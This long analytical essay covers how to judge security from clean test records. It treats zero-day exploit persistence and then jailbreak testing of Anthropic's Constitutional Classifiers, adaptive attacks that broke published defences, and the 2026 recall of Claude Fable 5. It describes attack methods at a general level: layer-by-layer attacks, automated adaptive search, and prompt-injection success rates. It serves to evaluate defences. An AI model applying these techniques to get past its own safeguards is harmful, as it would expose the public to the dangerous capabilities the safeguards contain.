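In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus, another seller of exploits, gave a shorter average lifetime, closer to one year, with a range from one month to three years. That would make persistence roughly 0.37. In the die example, an attacker using RAND's figure waits on a 1 or 2, while one using Brown's acts on any roll. Brown also said that patching and disclosure had become much more common in the preceding five years, so a collection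 built up over many years may overstate how long a new exploit will last.

RAND also estimated rediscovery, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate in a different kind of record. They collected more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers, of which 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system. These figures are revised, and Naked Security had reported 15% to 20% from the first version of the study.

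| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | About 200 that a seller kept secret | More than 2,600 that people reported |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider finds and discloses the flaw | Two or more parties independently find it |
| Period | One year | Several years for Chrome, about one for Android |
| Result | 5.7% | 12.7% |

Several differences in design could explain the gap. Bounty hunters search Chrome and Android intensively, and the makers' records include only flaws that at least one of them found. Professionals may have chosen the flaws in a private stockpile because those flaws were harder to find. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) pointed out that the time period matters too. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, held constant, the share of flaws that outsiders find reaches about 21% in four years. Outsiders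 found one of the five open flaws in the leaked Windows attacks in about four years, which is what RAND's rate predicts, though the sample is small.

In the Chrome and Android data, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. Different people seem to find the same flaw at about the same time, perhaps because they are examining the same new code or using the same new tool. Repairs also limit the number of rediscoveries, since people have less reason to look for a flaw once the maker has fixed it. Nobody reports or repairs a flaw that an attacker keeps in reserve, so the search for it continues.

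Neither study could measure how often someone else found the same flaw and kept it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of government stockpiles worry most about rival intelligence services finding the same flaw, whereas RAND measured how often flaws became public. This gap is serious for anyone deciding whether the NSA should report a flaw, but it matters less for estimating how long an attack will keep working, because a rival who keeps the flaw secret does not stop the first holder from using it.

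Even after a flaw is made public, attacks that use it still work on computers without the fix. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. Two months later, WannaCry spread among computers that did not have the fix. How long an attack keeps working therefore depends on the target as well as the flaw, and a single average for all targets will be too low for those that install fixes slowly.

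### What AI flaw-finding does to stored attacks

RAND's collection dates from when people did most of the searching. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, reported in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that the leading models scored near zero on its hardest private tests until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. These tests required a model to find flaws and build working exploits from them. In September 2026, Ferren, Segal and Doshi wrote in *The Cyber Gap*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that AI tools could find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could repair them, and that the same tools could strengthen software on a large scale.

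This is evidence about how quickly AI systems find flaws, and the effect on stored attacks is an inference from it. A defender whose tools find many of the flaws in its software will sometimes repair one that an opponent was saving. No study like RAND's has yet measured how often this happens.

The model gives the direction of the effect. Axelrod and Iliev had argued in 2014 that a growing market for zero-days would lead more people to search, which would lower persistence and make attackers use what they had sooner. AI searching should do the same. With stealth fixed at 0.2 and stakes from a fair die, the effect of persistence is:

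| Persistence | Value of holding the attack | Threshold | Rolls on which the attacker waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.18 | 3.50 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 0.8 | 4.69 | 2.53 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.6 | 4.39 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 4.27 | 0.77 | None |

An attacker who expects to lose a method soon has less to gain by saving it. If defenders announced a large AI search for vulnerabilities in widely used software, attackers with methods in reserve might hurry to use them before the search was finished. A rise in attacks during the search would then be partly a sign that it was working. Afterwards, a record of few attacks would be better evidence of security than before, because fewer attackers would have a reason to hold back a working method.

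AI also lowers the threshold by helping attackers find replacements. Suppose an attacker who loses a method has an even chance of finding another by the start of each new period. With persistence back at 0.8, the threshold falls from 2.53 to 1.04, so the attacker has little reason to wait even on a 1. Volt Typhoon may have had a similar supply of new methods. Lumen's researchers saw it use zero-days in several products and continue to develop new ways in.

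Three things could weaken or reverse the effect. First, finding a flaw shortens an attack's life only once someone repairs the flaw, and Ferren and colleagues say that repair is slower than discovery. Second, better detection of attacks in progress would lower stealth, which makes attackers more patient. Third, when the stakes vary widely, an attacker may wait even with a short-lived attack. With payoffs of 1 to 32 and a persistence of only 0.4, the attacker still waits on the two lowest faces.

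Repairing flaws also does little against an intruder who is already inside with valid passwords. Volt Typhoon, for example, could keep its dormant access even after the flaws it first used to enter were fixed.

### Attackers who cannot afford to wait

One can reasonably doubt that many attackers keep a working method in reserve. Waiting brings in no money, and Axelrod and Iliev agree that some attackers have no reason to do it. A criminal who sells stolen card details, for example, gains about the same in any month. When the stakes are constant, waiting only delays the gain and risks losing the method, so the best policy is to use the method as soon and for as long as possible. A researcher who wants a bounty also has reason not to wait, because the prize goes to whoever reports the flaw first.

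Impatience has the same effect when the stakes vary. If the attacker in the die example values a gain next period at 40% of a gain today, perhaps because of debts or an employer who wants results, the threshold falls below 1, so any roll is good enough.

Axelrod's 1979 article uses a dice game to show the cost of waiting. His figures correspond to a player who pays $3.50 for each roll and may stop at any time to collect $3 per spot. On average, holding out for a 3 or better earns $8.25, taking the first roll earns $7, and holding out for a 6 loses $3. If each roll cost more than $7.50, the player should take the first one. Axelrod noted that this kind of calculation ignores the risk of running out of money before getting a good roll.

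Keeping attacks in reserve takes a lot of effort, even for a government. By RAND's figures, an attack saved for a crisis ten years away has only about a one-in-four chance of still working by then, so a state that wants to be reasonably sure of having one needs a stockpile. With ten such attacks, the chance that at least one still works is about 94%, if each fails independently of the others. The state also has to keep checking that its methods work, as Volt Typhoon did when it returned to collect fresh passwords. Lumen's lead researcher remarked on how much effort the group spent just on making its operations hard to discover and trace.

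The objection is therefore a serious one, and a defender can include it in the calculation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some opponent holds a working attack: a 27% chance that an impatient opponent holds one and a 3% chance that the holder can wait for years. A long quiet period with good monitoring nearly rules out the impatient holder. The overall chance falls from 30% to about 4%, so the record is useful. But the chance that a patient opponent holds an attack rises slightly, from 3% to about 4%, and that opponent is the one most likely to act in a crisis.

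## AI safeguards that held until the attackers changed

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers in several rounds since 2024 and published the results. The attackers, the prizes and the classifiers changed between rounds, which helps show what the clean results depended on. Other researchers have compared attacks more directly by testing the same safeguard against standard methods and then against methods designed for it.

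### How the classifiers work

The name comes from a constitution, a written list of rules about what the model may and may not provide. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic uses a language model to write many example requests and answers, some allowed and some forbidden. It then translates the examples, rewords them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms.

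In the original design, an input classifier checks each request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop the output partway. The model is also trained to refuse harmful requests, so a jailbreak has to get past all three.

Anthropic can make the classifiers stricter by lowering the score at which they block content, but this also makes them refuse more harmless requests. A record of failed attacks therefore applies only to the design and blocking threshold that were tested.

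### Two months without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic found that the prototype that 183 people attacked in 2024 refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The company conceded that this rate was impractically high.

Anthropic had invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, professional red teamers and newcomers. It counted people as active if they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants knew how the system was built. For most of the test, they could also resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. A language model graded the answers, and an answer passed if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards.

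None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, although nine passed more than six. Anthropic also applied a stricter rule that required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's. Under that rule, nobody answered more than six questions across all their reports.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak. He thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also have shown worrying gaps. The results support him. Anthropic paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for partial jailbreaks. Four reports contained a passing answer to even the hardest question, and more than 30 contained one to the easiest. A group that pooled its methods could therefore have answered all ten questions at half detail, although no single report did.

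Anthropic made this choice because it was most worried about people without expertise, who would need reliable help at nearly every step of a long process. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. Anthropic used a similar model, with partial information at the remaining steps, and called it illustrative. But the steps are unlikely to be independent, and someone who fails at one step can try another method. Anthropic also thought that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores indicated, because participants had learned to satisfy the grader with long, padded answers.

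One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic excluded the report because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would still have received the text, so the report counts as a successful attack when judging the security of the whole system.

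### A week in public

The February 2025 public demonstration used an updated version that customers could tolerate because it raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

The demonstration opened without a prize. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid $55,000 in total to the four people who passed all eight, one of whom had a universal jailbreak. All four succeeded in the last two days, perhaps because of the money, the time people had already spent, or both. One week's results are not enough to tell which.

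The size of the test also depends on who is counted. In all, 13,960 people tried the demonstration, spending more than 10,000 hours on over 800,000 chats. Anthropic's figures of 339 participants and 3,700 hours cover only those who passed at least one question. This leaves out casual visitors, but it raises the success rate from 0.03% (four successes among 13,960 people) to 1.2% (four among 339).

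Anthropic pointed out two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants could ask an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a live service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

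### The January 2026 version

Further testing showed that attackers could make the request and the answer each look harmless by itself, because the input and output classifiers worked separately. Anthropic replaced them with a classifier that reads the request and answer together. In the final version, a check on the model's internal activity that takes little compute screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to this stronger classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary Anthropic published alongside the technical paper, the system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

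Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on this version. None of them answered all eight target questions in full detail, or even in half detail. They found one "high-risk" attack, which Anthropic defines as one that answers more than five of the eight questions at half detail or better. The paper compares this result with three earlier versions:

| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
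|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 at half detail |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 at half detail |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail |
| January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | None at half detail |

The new version has the lowest rate of high-risk attacks per attempt, but the counts of successful attacks are small. If it were no better than the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with a 32% chance of finding none. Under the same assumption, the chance of finding at most one high-risk attack would be about 12%. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, which they rarely are, so the evidence of improvement is probably even weaker.

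Other differences between the tests strengthen the case for the new version. Its testers could earn up to $35,000, and Anthropic gave them sample questions and the grading criteria, which it had found to improve submissions. Failed attacks are stronger evidence of security when the attackers are better equipped. The new version may well be more secure, but the count of successful attacks does not establish that.

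The results for the two-classifier version show more clearly how much depends on who attacks. Testers in the bounty found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Anthropic reports in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty's record alone would not have revealed them.

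The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has also tested Anthropic's safeguards. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. More than 3,700 hours of earlier human testing had produced only one full success.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations found the same pattern when they attacked a much wider set of twelve published defences (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others were meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in an email, web page or other material that an AI system reads while working for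 someone else.

The attacks repeated a cycle of proposing an input, scoring the result, keeping the best candidates and trying to improve them. Depending on the defence, a program, a language model or a person proposed the inputs.

| Kind of defence | Success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 95% or more; RPO, 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
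| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 90% or more; PIGuard, 71% |
| Hidden checks for tampering | Data Sentinel, above 80%; MELON, 95% |

MetaSecAlign reported an attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of prompt injections. That test used a fixed attack written before the defence existed.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show how little such a test can reveal. Nasr and colleagues ran the standard attack on up to 80 scenarios, with each of seven defences and with no added defence, and it never succeeded. By the rule of three, no successes in 80 scenarios gives an upper bound of about 4%, but only on the success rate of the standard attack. Adaptive search then succeeded in 75% of scenarios without an added defence, and in 47% to 81% with one. The standard attack also did not reveal differences between the defences, two of which cut the adaptive success rate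 by about a third.

These results do not transfer directly to Anthropic's classifiers, which were not among the twelve. Several of the defences were only additions to a prompt, and most of the detectors were small models. The researchers also used a great deal of computing power, and their search had access to each detector's confidence scores. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, rather than how hard it was to break. Their conclusion is close to Herley's. They write that the most a good evaluation can do is "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*".

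### From 0% to 71% on the same safeguards

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (*STACK*, 2025) tested a system much more like Anthropic's. They built an open-source copy of the general design, with a language model between an input classifier and an output classifier. They set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which favoured the defender because most uses could not tolerate so many refusals.

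The researchers first tried three standard attacks on a set of requests whose answers could cause severe harm. Against the best pair of classifiers, none succeeded on any request, although the most effective attack tried up to 40 rewordings of each. They then used an attack designed for layered defences, which deals with each layer in turn and combines the results. It succeeded on 71% of the requests. When they developed the classifier part of this attack on a different system and then transferred it, the attack succeeded on 33%.

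The model, the classifiers and the requests stayed the same, so the attack alone accounts for the rise in success rate from 0% to 71%. The 71% comes from the best of four versions of the attack, so it reflects what a persistent attacker could achieve rather than the result of a typical attempt. Even that version succeeded less often than the strongest standard attack did against a model with no classifiers, so the classifiers still gave some protection.

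McKenzie and colleagues warned that Anthropic's method of testing, human red teaming over a limited period, may represent attackers of low or medium sophistication well but "could severely overestimate system security". They also reported weaknesses in the safeguards of two commercial models, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which they found by attacking the layers separately. Their 33% result applies less widely, because they expected the transferred attack to fail against a classifier that reads an answer while the model is still writing it, as Anthropic's does.

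### Fixed and adaptive attacks on 7,826 requests

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the June 2026 study of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, made a similar comparison on a much larger scale. It used the same 7,826 harmful requests for fixed and adaptive attacks. The fixed attacks disguised each request with one of six ready-made templates. In the strongest adaptive attack, another language model wrote several versions of a request, dropped the weak ones and revised the rest based on the target's replies.

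| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates, success per attempt | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Adaptive search, success per request | 8.52% | 5.02% |

The rates in the table exaggerate the difference, because the study counted each template as a separate attempt but a whole adaptive search as one. Against Opus 4.8, the templates succeeded 80 times, so they worked on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1%. The adaptive search worked on 667 requests, so by that count it was at least eight times as successful as all six templates together, rather than fifty times. Against Fable 5, it was at least 23 times as successful.

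One of the study's three original AI judges confirmed nearly every apparent success it saw, so an attack usually needed only one other judge's vote to count as a success. A later revision used five judges from five companies and required four to agree. The strictest confirmed 20% of the apparent successes and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. The success rate against Fable 5, across adaptive search and a simpler persuasion attack, was 4.45% if one judge was enough, 2.72% if four had to agree, and 0.82% if all five did. Nobody has checked a large number of the judgements by hand.

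Much of Fable 5's better result also came from not replying. It replied to only 56% of the attempts in those two kinds of attack, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, adaptive search succeeded at nearly the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Refusing to engage does protect a system, but it also makes the system less useful to legitimate users, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

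The revision added a newer model, Fable 5.1. The same two kinds of attack succeeded against it 8.19% of the time, compared with 2.72% for Fable 5. A clean record for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. But the researchers had also switched to a newer attacking model, which may explain some of the increase.

None of these tests included the filters and monitoring that surround Anthropic's models in normal use, which would reduce the success rates, according to the study. The tests measure only the models' own resistance, which is one of the layers an attacker has to get past.

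### What testing hours measure

Developers usually describe the effort behind a clean record in hours, as Anthropic did when it cited 1,000 hours of contest effort for Fable 5. For the prototype test, Anthropic estimated the hours from its logs by adding up the blocks of time in which each person used the system, then adjusted the total using a survey of how long participants said they had worked. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000" was a cautious summary.

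The 183 people spent 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours each. In later tests of the previous generation, the finders of the four universal jailbreaks reported that each took 27 hours on average. The universal jailbreak against the single-classifier version took 100 hours. Suppose a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours because each step depends on what that person learned from the last. Two tests could both be reported as 3,000 hours, even though 300 people spending ten hours each would miss the jailbreak and 30 people spending 100 hours each might find it several times.

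Attackers differ in skill as much as in the time they have. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared the results with those of their automated search in 29 scenarios. The participants as a group broke all 29, and the search broke 69%. Of the three people who tried every scenario, the best broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A group can therefore achieve much more than its strongest member, partly because different people try different things.

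Automation further weakens the link between hours and effort. Testing on the January 2026 version averaged about 114 attempts an hour over 1,736 hours, and a program running on many machines could make far more per hour. Counting attempts instead of hours does not give a fair comparison either, because people learn from each failure in ways that a simple program does not.

An attacker's knowledge of a defence can matter more than the time spent attacking it. MELON, one of the twelve defences, runs a task twice and compares the results to detect hidden instructions. When the search had no information about MELON, 76% of attacks on one model succeeded. When the attacking model had a description of how MELON worked, 95% succeeded. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence, as Anthropic largely did with its prototype.

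Feedback also helps attackers. In the STACK study, the attacker behind the 71% result could tell which layer had blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make all refusals look alike to hide this information. A test that gives attackers more feedback than the real service does will find more weaknesses, so failed attacks in that test are better evidence of security.

Safeguards cannot stop requests that bypass them, and even a perfect test of the safeguards does not cover those requests. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that, for 11 months, the biological-weapons classifiers did not cover exchanges with contractors. No amount of time spent attacking the classifiers could have revealed this gap. The gap does not show that anyone misused the model.

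Live monitoring can miss misuse too. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for signs of misuse after it replies. Since June 2026, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Misuse is a wider category than jailbreaks, so these cases do not necessarily involve a failure of the classifiers, but they do show that Anthropic's earlier picture of how people were using its models was incomplete.

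### A higher price for attackers

In 2025, Anthropic predicted that some universal jailbreaks would get past its classifiers, but that attackers would need far more effort to find them. By that standard, a successful attack does not make a safeguard useless, because most people who might misuse a model have limited time and skill.

Anthropic confirmed that the automated attack of February 2026 would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. But UK AISI noted that the attack had taken months of research and development, while Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with less time. Even with UK AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack.

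A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. Someone without expertise might not notice the errors. The gap between the two results worried Anthropic, however, because it suggested that attackers could find other jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

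Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though they broke every one they tried. Suppose 1,000 people would spend a day trying to misuse a model and five would spend six months. A safeguard that takes three months of expert work to break would stop the 1,000 but not the five. That helps a lot if each attacker can do only limited harm, but much less if any of the five could cause a catastrophe.

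The gain also depends on whether successful attackers share their methods. An attack that takes months to find may take only minutes to use. If one of the five published a method that anyone could copy, the other 1,000 could use it until the developer blocked it. UK AISI therefore withheld some details of its attack and released no code. It also told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack before publication, and both companies developed specific countermeasures.

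## The recall of Claude Fable 5 after a clean test record

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, although nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Without safeguards, the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 therefore has safety classifiers meant to stop ordinary users from using those skills. When the classifiers flag a request, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

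### What Anthropic reported at launch

Anthropic announced the release on 9 June in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and reported that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report of more than 300 pages, describes in more detail how the company tested the model.

| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
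|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Unnamed outside partner | Fable 5 | Single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | No compliance with harmful cyber requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks completed |
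| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | One working exploit for the Firefox browser, some simpler tasks, none universal |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single requests, partly extended to longer tasks |

The 1,000 hours came from the public bounty, which targeted a different model. Anthropic estimated the hours from the number of attempts, at a rate of one every 36 seconds. Participants could not connect their own programs to the model, which ruled out heavy automation, and they could not go back a step after a block. Anthropic listed these limits itself. For the private bounty, which did target Fable 5, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate, but only for submissions like those 2,000.

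The automated attacker could go back after a block and split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. This is good evidence that Fable 5 was harder to misuse. Anthropic considered the 5% unimportant because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

For single harmful requests, the outside partner tried thirty published techniques and none worked, while UK AISI designed its own attack and within hours got answers about finding and exploiting flaws. Adaptive attacks had exposed the same weakness in earlier classifier tests. UK AISI then extended its method to tasks where the model takes many steps by itself. The model sometimes carried out several malicious steps, but the team could not reliably get it to complete a long attack. UK AISI cautioned that the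 time it took does not measure how strong the safeguards were, because it had to adapt its methods to a new setting. It was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model.

Trajectory Labs also spent about five days trying the automated method that UK AISI had used against Anthropic's classifiers in February, and found no universal jailbreak. This is weak evidence that none existed, because the method had earlier taken several weeks to reproduce, even with UK AISI's help.

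Anthropic's launch announcement disclosed UK AISI's progress. As in 2025, Anthropic expected some universal jailbreaks to remain. It aimed to make them require enough time and resources that it could detect them before anyone used them on a large scale.

### From release to recall

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

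Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model had written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*) that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

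Most of what is known about the preceding day comes from people who spoke anonymously to reporters. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), they say Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. An official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that in a 1 p.m. call the company was told to take both models down within 90 minutes and was given no further details of the threat. Both accounts could be accurate, but they give different impressions of how much chance Anthropic had to respond.

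A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. *Fable 5 is back* (2026) cites a Tom's Hardware report in which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. But a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

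On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

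### Two readings of Amazon's report

The government's public case was that a user could get past the safeguards that were the main reason for thinking the model safe to release. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats in the same way, because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards is worse than a large one in a weaker model's, because it gives users access to more dangerous capabilities.

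Anthropic replied that the report had not demonstrated any of those special abilities. It gave the same material to other models, and several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it named, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

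Some outsiders who read the report agreed. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, who received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said in a PBS interview on 16 June (Sy and Hudgins, *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*) that many security experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted. He added that officials had released little about what had alarmed them, and that the two sides had already been fighting for months over the military's use of AI. That dispute makes it harder to treat the order as a purely technical judgment of the safeguards.

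Much of the disagreement came from the word "jailbreak". Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and the government said somebody had got past the safeguards, which requires only a task-specific jailbreak. Both statements were true of Fable 5 on 12 June. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) described the restriction as "bypassed within days", and Anthropic could still cite a test record with no universal jailbreak.

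Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. It sorts jailbreaks into three kinds by what the user obtains. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to one of these probably harmless requests, a narrow harmful jailbreak gets a specific dangerous answer, and a universal jailbreak gives access to a whole class of dangerous answers. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

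These arguments don't address the reasonable worry that a method may be able to do more than the tester's output shows. UK AISI's attack first produced answers to single questions, and after about two more days' work it produced several steps of malicious action. An official who saw a harmless result from Amazon's method on Thursday could not know what the same method might produce by Monday. Anthropic later addressed this worry by reviewing the evidence for two weeks and finding no Mythos-level ability in it, but the government had to decide without that review.

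### If no jailbreak is acceptable

Anthropic objected to both the evidence for the order and the standard behind it. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. The government never published such a standard, so this is Anthropic's interpretation of the order.

If a rule allowed no jailbreaks at all, no amount of testing could show that a model meets it, because of Herley's asymmetry. The rule would also penalize developers for testing carefully, because those who pay more people to look for jailbreaks will find more narrow ones. Fable 5 would have failed the rule before its release, since Anthropic already knew of UK AISI's attack.

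The fix Anthropic made before the model returned would not have met the rule either. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases (CyberScoop reported 99.9%). If 1% of attempts got through, independently of one another, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

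The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, and it passes them to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. The classifier stopped people from using this method to get answers from Fable 5, but it probably did little to reduce what an attacker could learn.

The government did not consistently apply a no-jailbreak rule afterwards. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went public in July after Washington lifted its restrictions on access, and UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for it within hours. By the measure Anthropic had used in June, that was a much worse result than Fable 5's. A government might defend the difference by arguing that GPT-5.6 Sol was less dangerous once jailbroken, so broader jailbreaks mattered less, but it would then need to explain how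 it weighs the strength of a model's safeguards against the model's capabilities. Christopher Padilla, a Commerce Department official under George W. Bush, criticised the episode in CyberScoop as an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

### Scoring a jailbreak against other tools

After the recall, Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale so that developers and governments could agree on how serious a finding is. Anthropic published a draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, in July. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

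| Axis | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already give the same help | The answers speed up even experts |
| Breadth | The method works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

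The sum of the four scores sets the level. Assessors may raise the level, for example if a narrow method has revealed a serious flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. But if a finding scores zero for capability gain, the scoring stops and the finding is informational, however broad or easy the method is.

That exception would have decided the June case. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, as Anthropic found, the capability gain was zero and the finding that led to the recall would get the lowest score on the scale. The scale therefore assumes Anthropic's side of the argument. A bypass that gives attackers nothing new does little harm, so this does not make the scale wrong, but a government that disagreed in June would have to accept that premise before the scale could settle the dispute.

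The comparison with existing tools also changes over time, so the same output in the earlier Log4Shell example counts as serious in 2021 but scores zero today.

As a result, the count of serious jailbreaks recorded under the scale can fall without any improvement in a developer's safeguards, because rival models have become more capable. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models and a jailbreak exists for each. If the assessor of each jailbreak counts the other four models as existing tools, all five findings score zero, even though any one of the jailbreaks would greatly help an attacker who had none of these models. An assessor could avoid this by comparing each finding with the tools available without any jailbreak.

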